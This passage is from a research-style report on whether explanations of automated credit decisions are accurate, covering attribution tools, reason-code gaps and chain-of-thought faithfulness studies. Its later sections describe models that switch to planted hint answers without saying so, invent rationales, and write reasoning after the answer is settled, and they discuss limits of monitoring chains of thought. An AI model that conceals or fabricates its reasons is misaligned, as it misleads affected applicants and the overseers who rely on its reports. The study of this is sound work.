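| Matched applicants approved (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
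| Change in predicted default risk | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Rejected applicants who would now pass | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the first group of SHAP tools did far better than LIME, which was only slightly better than chance. Small choices in how to use a method also affected the results. Of the two tools that ranked SHAP values by size alone, the worse one had 24% of its matched applicants approved.

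On the logistic regression, SHAP does better than LIME when the test holds the named features fixed, and LIME does better when the test changes them. The first test resembles sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness, so the reversal in ranking that Shanklin and colleagues constructed with invented numbers also occurs in real credit data.

A feature that the model barely uses can pass the matching test if it is closely correlated with one that the model relies on. To address this, the researchers also changed the feature most correlated with each named one. With the complex models, the features named by the first group of SHAP tools always had more effect than their closest correlates. For LIME, this was true only 56% of the time.

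Even with the best tool, changing the four features it identified moved only 15% of rejected applicants below the cut-off on the complex models. Some applicants started far above the cut-off, and a model with hundreds of features gives little weight to any four. Results for the companies' own models varied more, from 11% to 38%.

These numbers all describe features, but applicants receive reason codes. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names from the companies, so the study did not test how lenders translate features into codes. A poor translation could make a notice inaccurate even if the tool is accurate. The models were also less refined than a bank's would normally be. The study is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often real notices are wrong.

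### How often the tools agree

Blattner and colleagues also counted how many of the four features each pair of tools shared for the same applicant and model. On the logistic regression, pairs from the better SHAP group shared 2.4 on average. On the complex models, they shared 1.8, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3.

Some of this disagreement is superficial. One tool may list the change in all monthly balances where another lists the change in store card balances, and a lender might use the same code for both. The researchers therefore grouped the features into broader categories and counted again. They conclude that most of the disagreement between accurate tools disappears when they account for categories and correlations.

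The counts for the complex models only partly support this. With 14 categories based on what a feature describes, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, agreement in the better SHAP group rose from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 only with four categories based on loan type, and a loan type such as "credit card" hardly explains a denial. The features that pairs of these tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random features, so they were related but far from interchangeable. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, each with a good tool, and still send an applicant noticeably different notices.

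The researchers warn against treating agreement as a goal in itself, because an accurate tool should disagree with a bad one. Different models can also reject the same person for different reasons. Only 30% of the features that the better SHAP tools named were the same for the boosted trees and the large neural network.

### Proxy models and current practice

Some lenders used to avoid these problems by training a simpler, linear "proxy" model to imitate the complex model's outputs, then reading the reasons from the proxy with familiar methods. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes wide agreement that proxies can't accurately measure the importance of individual variables in the original model, and advises lenders not to use them for adverse action notices. The framework came out of discussions among large banks that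 build such models, so it is partly the industry's account of its own practice, but here the banks are ruling out a method that is inexpensive and convenient for lenders.

Blattner and colleagues didn't test a separate proxy of this kind, but two of their results fit the warning. LIME, which relies on a small linear proxy for each applicant, did badly on the complex models. When the better SHAP tools were applied to the logistic regression and the boosted trees, only a quarter of the features they named were the same for both models. The logistic regression was trained to predict defaults, not to imitate the trees, so a proxy built to imitate them might do better. Still, a lender that used its old scorecard-style model to explain a new one would probably get many of the reasons wrong.

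According to the framework, lenders increasingly use Shapley values, while some prefer to constrain the model until it is simple enough to interpret directly. FinRegLab considers it normal for accurate tools to give somewhat different results, since these depend on the comparison group, the sample size and other technical choices.

Banks differ more on how to group features into reasons. A bank might combine "delinquency on all trades in last 6 months" with "delinquency on all trades currently" into one reason about recent delinquencies. The framework describes adding up the individual contributions, and warns that careless grouping can hide how the model works. Addition can also introduce errors because, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values. In the Wells Fargo example, the second applicant's two balance features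 add up to −0.17, but the balance group has a share of −0.33. The ranking of reasons stays the same in that case, but it might change when two factors are nearly tied.

Lenders must give accurate reasons, but FinRegLab notes that the rules contain no metric or threshold for accuracy. A 2022 CFPB circular told lenders to validate their methods for producing reasons, especially methods that approximate the model, but didn't specify how. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, though the accuracy requirement still applies. A bank whose tool scored 28% on the matching test would have no official threshold for judging whether that was too high.

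## What happens when the true reason is not on the list?

A lender that has found the right factor still needs a code for it, and the list may not have one. Suppose a lender's model denies an application mainly because of the applicant's profession, and the lender's list has no entry for occupation. This is a coverage gap, and the lender can respond to it in three ways:

- It can pick the nearest code, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". That is false if the model didn't score income.
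- It can pick "other". That is true, but the applicant learns nothing unless someone writes in the actual reason.
- It can pick a code vague enough to fit, such as "employment information". That is also true, and almost as uninformative.

Vague codes are easy to overlook because nobody can call them false. For example, hospital prescribing software may prompt doctors for a coded reason when they override a drug warning. "Benefit outweighs risk" would be true of nearly every override by a careful doctor, so a reviewer learns very little about the patient from it.

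### How many codes end up false

Suppose a list has a code for the true reason in 90% of denials, and the lender always chooses correctly when the code exists. To keep things simple, each notice gives one reason and the list has no vague codes. Out of 1,000 denials, 900 get a true code and 100 fall into the gap. If the lender marks a share *u* of the gap cases "other" and gives the rest the nearest code, then

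false share of specific codes = 0.1(1 − *u*) / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *u*)]

| Gap cases marked "other" | "Other" notices per 1,000 | False codes per 1,000 | False share of specific codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The same list can therefore produce no false codes or one in ten, depending on how readily the lender uses "other". An auditor who has only the notices can count the "other" codes but not the false ones. Twenty "other" notices could come from this list, along with 80 false codes, or from a list that covers 98% of reasons, with no false codes. A lender that reports no "other" cases may have a complete list, or may be giving a false code whenever the true reason is missing from it. To find out which, the auditor has to compare a sample of the specific codes with the actual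 reasons.

The more reasons a notice gives, the more likely it is that at least one isn't on the list. If each of four reasons had an independent 90% chance of being on the list, only 66% of notices would have a code for all four. In practice, the missing reasons probably cluster in the same notices, since an applicant who is unusual in one way is often unusual in others. The false codes would then go mostly to applicants the list's designers didn't have in mind.

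### The two withdrawn circulars

Regulation B bars lenders from ticking the nearest entry on a printed checklist when the true reason isn't listed. The lender must instead change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) applied this ban to lenders that use artificial intelligence or other complex models.

The circular also dealt with codes that are too broad. In its example of a lender that counts an applicant's profession against them, the CFPB thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of its effect on future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" would probably not be enough. The lender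 would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. The bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The bureau argued that giving a factor a specific name is especially important when its link to creditworthiness isn't obvious, because lenders don't have to explain how the factor affected their decision.

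The CFPB's earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concerned lenders that can't identify the true reason. The bureau held that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defense. A lender that honestly wrote under "other" that its model was too complicated to explain would therefore not have satisfied the bureau either.

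Both circulars appear on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list with the date May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave three reasons. It wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when it would reduce compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement and so had less need for guidance, and it did not think reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It also objected that many of its past interpretations went beyond the statutes, but it did not give either circular as an example. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

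The regulation stayed in force, including the requirement to give specific reasons and the ban on ticking the nearest entry. The withdrawal mainly affects vague codes. Lenders can argue about what "specific" means, and the bureau's published view no longer counts against a lender that writes "purchasing history". State attorneys general and other federal regulators also enforce these laws, and they can still interpret "specific" as the bureau did in 2023.

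### How often people leave the list

The rule works only if whoever fills in the form notices that the list doesn't fit and writes something else. Survey researchers have tested how often people do this by asking some respondents a question with a list of answers and others the same question without one.

*Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes experiments by Schuman and Presser. One question was what people would most prefer in a job. Some respondents answered in their own words, and others chose from a card with five options. The researchers sorted the free answers into categories, five of which matched the options on the card.

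| Answer | Chosen from the card | Given freely |
|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment (free version: stimulating work) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement (free version: opportunity for promotion) | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Anything outside the five options | 1% | Nearly 60% |

Most people who answered freely wanted something that wasn't on the card, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Hardly anyone who had the card mentioned these things. Schuman and Presser suspected that they had chosen poor options, so they wrote a new list based on the free answers and repeated the experiment. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said when they had no list.

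Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* (2020) reports a smaller difference in a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election. The poll asked which issue mattered most to respondents' vote. Among those given five options, 8% volunteered a different answer. Among those given no list, 43% gave an answer that wasn't one of the five.

If everyone with an off-list answer had needed to leave the list, these figures would put *u* at about 2% in the job experiment and about 20% in the poll. At 20%, the list in the earlier example would produce 80 false codes per 1,000 denials. These estimates probably overstate the problem, because a list can remind people of an answer they truly prefer. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that answers chosen from a well-made list are sometimes more valid than free ones. The questions were also about preferences. A loan officer with a file to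 consult may be more careful than someone answering a poll.

People seem more likely to choose an alternative when it is visible. Schuman and Presser asked people about proposed laws that almost nobody had heard of. 30% of respondents gave an opinion when the question didn't mention the possibility of having none, compared with 10% or fewer when it did. The card in the job experiment had no line for "something else", but the sample credit form has one for "other", so lenders' staff may give a reason outside the list more readily than respondents in the job experiment did.

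The list also changed the differences between groups. Among people who had the card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the free answers showed no such difference. Likewise, when denial codes are compared across groups of applicants, the list may have created or hidden some of the patterns.

### Catch-all codes in content moderation

The largest public collection of coded reasons comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database each time they remove or restrict content. The database leaves out the content itself to protect privacy, so outsiders depend heavily on the codes and can't check whether a code fits the post.

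*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyzes 353 million statements from eight social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days. On five of the platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covered nudity, banned goods, age restrictions and language requirements. Platforms could add a more precise keyword. YouTube did so for about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it hadn't finished matching its own rules to the list. X used "other" for 43% of its statements and described these only as policy violations.

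X also classified 99.8% of the content it moderated as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. That figure is hard to believe for a network built on short posts, and it stands out because the label was applied to almost everything. If X had misclassified one post in twenty, nobody outside the company could have noticed from the database.

*Automated Transparency* (2024) found that platforms based 99.8% of decisions on their own terms of service rather than on the law. Platforms report the legal basis and the category in separate fields, so a platform can cite its terms and still choose a specific category such as fraud. The figure is therefore not the share of decisions in a catch-all category, although Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) sometimes treat it that way in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*.

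Their own analysis better explains why catch-alls fill up. The database now has 17 categories, of which 14 name a kind of harmful or illegal content and three are catch-alls. The main catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", includes sub-codes for age-specific restrictions and for goods the platform doesn't permit, which overlap with the categories for protecting minors and for unsafe or prohibited products. It also applies to anything a platform's terms prohibit, so a moderator who removes an advertisement for a banned product has two accurate categories and no rule for choosing between them.

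Some decisions fit only the catch-all category. Ranucci and colleagues point out that no specific category covers an account that failed a seller-verification requirement or didn't meet the conditions for membership. The catch-all therefore contains these decisions as well as some that belong in a specific category, so its size doesn't show how many decisions the list fails to cover.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 match passages from the written policies of 31 services to the categories. The main catch-all received 21.4% of the 6,225 matches, more than any other category. They argue that a classifier has no legal liability, so the design of the list may be partly responsible for what looks like evasion by platforms. The overlap in the published codes is better evidence for this than the classifier's results, because only 12% of the model's catch-all labels matched when one of the researchers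 labeled a sample by hand.

The EU harmonized the platforms' transparency reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements from the following six months and concluded that many of the problems found by earlier studies remained.

### Whether language models use "other"

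A language model that chooses codes needs to recognize when none of them applies. In *CARRE*, Kim, Park and Cho (2026) tested a similar ability using a system for a telephone company trying to keep customers from canceling. A statistical model predicts which customers will leave, and a language model labels each one with a likely reason.

The prompt contained six labels and a rule for each, in order of priority. For example, a customer with a monthly contract and charges of at least $80 was "price sensitive", and one who paid by electronic check was "payment friction". Customers who met none of the first five rules were "other". The researchers gave four models the same 30 customers, five for each label, and counted how often each model's label matched the one the rules produced.

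| Model | Agreement on all 30 cases | Agreement on the "other" cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 4 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0% | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.7% | 0 of 5 |

Llama and Qwen gave every customer in the last column a specific reason that the rules excluded. Qwen never used "other" at all. GPT-4o mini did well on these cases despite its poor overall accuracy, so how readily a model uses "other" doesn't depend simply on how accurate it is in general. Five cases are too few to conclude much more, and all four models are far behind the current frontier.

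GPT-4o did worse in a larger test with 136 customers and a different prompt. It agreed with the rules on only 48% of the "other" cases, mostly because it overused the label "support deficit". That label applied only to customers who had internet service, no technical support and no online security. Kim and colleagues added an instruction that all three conditions must hold, along with a clearer rule for ties. Agreement on "other" rose to 88%, but the model then used "support deficit" too rarely and got only 60% of those cases right. The researchers used the same customers to find the errors and to test the correction, so the improvement might be smaller with new customers.

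As the researchers stress, these scores measure how well a model follows rules. They don't measure self-knowledge, because the language model was explaining a prediction it hadn't made. The labels described the customer, and rules in the prompt determined the correct answer. A model that reports on its own decision has a harder task, because it must first identify its actual reason and then determine that the reason isn't on the list. Newer models would probably follow six written rules better, but that wouldn't show that they can do this harder task.

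A written explanation may not reveal that a model chose the wrong code. Under the rules, one customer of three months was a "contract risk", but GPT-4o chose "low engagement" and wrote a fluent explanation of why a one-year contract would suit a customer with low engagement. Two language models gave the explanation full marks for faithfulness, coherence and usefulness. The researchers found the error only by checking the chosen code against the rules.

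### Why longer lists don't solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to add codes. Longer and finer lists cover more cases, but people and models apply them less consistently because more of the entries resemble each other. If *c* is the share of cases that the list covers and *a* is the share of covered cases that get the right code, then

share of cases with the right code = *c* × *a*

Suppose a list of 20 codes covers 90% of reasons and staff apply it correctly 95% of the time. They give the right code in 85.5% of cases. A list of 80 codes might cover 98% of reasons, but if accuracy falls to 85%, staff give the right code in only 83.3% of cases. The longer list is better only if accuracy stays above about 87%. These are invented figures, and the break-even point will differ between lists.

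Blattner and colleagues found the same tension with computed reasons in their credit bureau tests. The better tools agreed more often on coarse categories than on fine ones, but the coarse categories explained less.

A side experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that near-duplicates can keep a search from finding the best option. Their system searches a catalog of offers, such as discounts and longer contracts, and keeps the five whose descriptions best match the customer. When the catalog had six offers, the five included the best one for the customer 85% of the time. When it had twelve, including slight variations on the originals, the five never included the best one, although they always included an offer of the right type. The experiment tested a text search over offers, not a model choosing reasons, so it is only an analogy.

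Confusing two specific reason codes is often less serious than choosing the wrong broad one. An applicant who reads "store card balances too high" when the problem was bank card balances still learns that they owe too much. The confusion matters more to an auditor who compares lenders, because two lenders with identical policies could report different reasons simply because their coding habits differ.

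Gaps in the list are easier to find when reasons are computed, because a lender can list every feature in its model and check that each one has a suitable code before it makes any decisions. Nobody can list every factor that a loan officer or a language model reporting its own reasons might use, so people find those gaps only case by case, if at all.

A table with a code for every feature can still omit the true reason when that reason is a combination of features. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization raised the risk only when they occurred together, so neither code alone would have described the problem. A lender could add codes for combinations, but the larger models in the credit bureau tests used 652 features, and covering every pair would take 212,226 more codes.

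## How often do free-form explanations leave out what drove the decision?

A free-form explanation can't have a coverage gap. If a language model denies a loan because a short credit history and high utilization occurred together, it can write that even if no code exists for the combination. But the model may still leave that reason out. Researchers have mostly tested for such omissions by adding a factor to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

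A free-form explanation can omit a factor that changed the decision, or give a reason that played no part in it. A model can also settle on its answer first and then write reasoning that has no effect on it. These failures often occur together but need different tests, which is partly why their published rates range from almost zero to over 80%.

### The hint experiment

The standard test has four steps:

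1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of the texts in those cases acknowledge the cue.

acknowledgment rate = switched cases whose text acknowledges the cue / all switched cases

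Nobody can look up a model's true reasons. But if the cue is the only change to the prompt and the answer moves to the cued option, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The test doesn't check the rest of the explanation, so a model could acknowledge every cue and still be wrong about its other reasons.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, describes an anatomy question put to Step-3.5-Flash, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought, often called the thinking, before a separate answer for the user. In its thinking, the model worked out that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A the correct option. It then noted that the answer key mentioned in the prompt gave C, and went with C. Its answer was only the letter "C". A researcher would count this case as an omission if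 they read only the answer, but as acknowledged if they read the thinking.

The method dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported whatever they had picked and never mentioned the pattern. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) altered the reasoning instead of the question to test whether it affected the answer, and found that this depended heavily on the task.

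In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint experiment to reasoning models. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Twelve open models

Those two widely known percentages describe only two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer.

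One cue only reordered the options, and it rarely caused a switch. The other five produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's text relied on the cue to reach its answer in 7,161 of these cases, an acknowledgment rate of 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

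Young also scored the same cases by a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other language models:

| Cue | Switched cases | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
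| A data tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor has the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other. A text can mention the professor and then argue for the answer for other reasons. The phrase search counts any mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor. The published figures don't support Young's claim that relative rankings were stable across the two methods. For example, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models under the first method and first under the second.

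The choice of judge therefore has a large effect on any such rate, and so does the wording of the cues. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a looser definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may all have contributed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a text only if it records a decision to follow the cue.

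An acknowledgment rate also leaves out how often a model follows cues in the first place. For an overseer, a more useful figure is the share of all cued runs in which the cue worked and the text didn't acknowledge it:

hidden influence = share of runs that switched × (1 − acknowledgment rate)

Qwen3.5-27B switched in 44.6% of its runs and acknowledged the cue in 68.3% of those cases. Seed-1.6-Flash switched in 22.4% of its runs and acknowledged the cue in 39.7% of those cases. Both models therefore switched without acknowledging the cue in about 14% of runs, though Qwen would look much safer if judged by acknowledgment alone.

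### The thinking and the answer

A person affected by a decision would normally see the model's answer, not its thinking. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the two texts separately for keywords connected with the cue. The 10,506 cases, from the same 12 models, were those in which the model gave the wrong answer that the cue pointed to:

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer doesn't mention it |
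|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mentions the cue** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answers would miss the cue in about two-thirds of these cases. Someone who also reads the thinking would find it in most of them, but 11.8% have no sign of it in either place.

The models differed most in how often they left the cue out of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the cue in 93.0% of its thinking traces but in none of its 819 answers. One question asked what share of Americans consider free media very important, and included a cue that gave B as the answer and attributed it to unauthorized access. GPT-OSS-120B discussed the unauthorized access in its thinking and then answered "B". DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer but told the user that it came from the hint about the answer key.

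Much of this gap comes from models giving no explanation rather than a false one. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that the models with the largest gaps usually answered with just the letter of their chosen option. The prompt had asked them only to select an option. A lender would ask for reasons, and a model that has to give some might mention the cue, leave it out or make up something else. The 55.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a denial letter would omit the real reason.

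The keyword search probably overcounts mentions in the thinking, because words like "source", "consistent" and "evaluation" come up in ordinary reasoning and the thinking is usually much longer than the answer. But this can't account for the whole gap. For the cue about unauthorized access, Young searched for words like "stolen" and "leaked", which exam questions seldom call for. In 62.7% of those cases, such words appeared in the thinking but not in the answer.

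### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable explanation has to simplify, and one that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result, with three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) omitting the cue in at least 80% of switched cases. They then had each model answer the same questions many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 texts would mention the cue. For the professor cue, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For cues placed in data tags or marked with black squares, extra attempts made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that many omissions of the professor come from selective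 reporting, because the model does mention the professor when sampled enough times.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds. If each text independently has a chance *p* of mentioning the cue, then

chance that at least one of *k* texts mentions it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at only 13% and *k* at 16, this is 89%. An applicant gets one letter, not 16.

Another of their tests supports the objection better. They took texts that omitted the cue, replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. So the reasoning often affected the answer, even though it never mentioned the cue. In those cases, the cue may have influenced the answer by shaping the reasoning.

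The same could happen in a lending decision. A remark in the file might lead a model to take a harsher view of the applicant's debts, and so to deny the loan. The explanation "debts too high" would describe a real step in the process but leave out why this applicant was denied when another with the same debts was approved. Barez and colleagues count completeness as a condition of faithfulness, but only for the causes that matter. US credit rules likewise forbid lenders to leave out a principal reason. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is useful to researchers studying how models reason, but for someone checking loan decisions, a missing principal reason is a failure in either case.

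### Omissions without planted hints

Real applications don't come with the answer attached, so the hint experiment may give a misleading picture of ordinary use. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a more realistic test of seven models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. A language model read some of the applications and proposed attributes that might sway a decision. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with a proposed attribute and one without, and the researchers checked whether the decisions changed and whether the chain of thought cited the attribute as a reason.

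Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Adding a sentence that described the applicant as a member of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application, but as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other version.

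An auditor who read either response alone would find nothing wrong with it, because the ratio was correct and lenders do consider such ratios. The auditor would have to compare the two responses to see that the ratio can't explain the difference.

In the hiring test, several models favored women or applicants whose names suggested they were Black, by about 3 to 5 percentage points, without giving gender or race as a reason.

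The experiment shows that explanations of loan decisions can omit a factor that matters, but a lender can't use the 12.4% to estimate how often this happens. A borderline application can go either way by chance, and if it does, an explanation that doesn't mention religion leaves nothing out. The statistical test shows that religion mattered overall, but not which flips it caused. The researchers were also looking for hidden factors, so they discarded any attribute that a model cited more than 30% of the time. Of the combinations of model and attribute in their results that didn't qualify as hidden biases, 83% failed because the model had cited the attribute. Even a remark that religion was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

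### Invented reasons

The two accounts of the debt ratio also substitute another reason for the one they leave out. Young found a clearer case of this in an answer by DeepSeek-R1 about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. The model's thinking contained good medical grounds for option B, but the cue pointed to D, which stated that mineral deposits on the catheter are less common in these patients. The model defended D in its answer by saying that diabetes makes urine more dilute, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits, but this argument did not appear in its thinking. The answer sounds like a specialist's considered view, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that an answer key was involved.

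Models also invent accounts of their reasoning when nobody is trying to mislead them. Barez and colleagues describe work at Anthropic by Jack Lindsey and others, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with features that calculated more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described the standard school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

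Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for invented reasoning in answers to ordinary factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, so one answer must be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, with explanations that correctly placed the two in different hemispheres. It also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200. Its reasoning in one of those answers was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

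The researchers flagged a pair only if the model was right much more often on one version than on the other, and if it leaned toward yes or no on that whole type of question in a way that fitted the errors. The share of flagged pairs was:

| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

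These rates can't be compared with the much higher ones from the hint experiments. A hint experiment counts only the cases in which the cue had an effect, while these rates are calculated over every pair, including the great majority that the model got right. They do show that this failure is rare on factual questions, especially in models that think at length. An earlier version of the work reported 3.2% to 19.6%, and the figures fell after the researchers removed ambiguous questions.

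A flagged pair might also have an innocent explanation, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. In many pairs the models did alter the facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. But for the typical model, about 18% of flagged pairs used the same facts with a different argument, which a change in recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly detect a model's leaning toward yes or no from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning.

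### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can't have produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by cutting off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asking for the answer. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

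The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One problem stated that 30% of a population owns a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four sets, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the altered step and got 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was available. In this case, the written steps clearly determined the answer. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning, probably because they could answer without it.

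In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer while the model was still writing. Another language model read the text so far and judged whether the text had indicated an answer yet. If the probe predicts the final answer long before the text indicates one, the model is still writing out deliberations after its answer has become predictable from its activations.

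On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe was far ahead. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probe and the reader improved more nearly together. The researchers measured how much the two differed in their rate of improvement, with zero meaning that the text kept pace with the model's internal state:

| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

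On hard questions, the gap almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but only halved for GPT-OSS-120B. Stopping each model as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the easier questions therefore contributed little to the answer. Backtracking and sudden realizations were more informative, since they occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the expected answer.

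*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. It compares the step-by-step reasoning behind the two answers, excluding the part that attributed the answer to a source. The texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that had led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. For the other models, a reader could have learned little from the reasoning about why the answer had changed.

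Reasoning written after a decision isn't necessarily false. A loan officer may refuse a loan because of a recent bankruptcy and write down that reason an hour later. Lanham and colleagues make the same point about models. But reasoning that helped produce an answer has fewer ways to be wrong about how the answer was reached than reasoning written afterwards.

### Easy cues and hard ones

A related objection to the hint experiment is that copying an answer from a cue takes no thought, so a model has no need to write about it. The model might write more about a cue that takes some work to use.

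Scott Emmons and colleagues found this with Google's Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot and Hao repeated the test with 11 models from six developers or model families in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (2026). Simple cues stated the answer, while complex cues encoded it. For example, one complex cue gave the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the cue points to C.

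With simple cues, every model chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue more often than it chose that answer when no cue was given. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5, so the problem persists in newer models. With complex cues, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that used the cue generally worked through the arithmetic in their text. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports the same pattern, with models frequently mentioning hints in the form of equations but often adopting directly stated answers without mentioning the hint.

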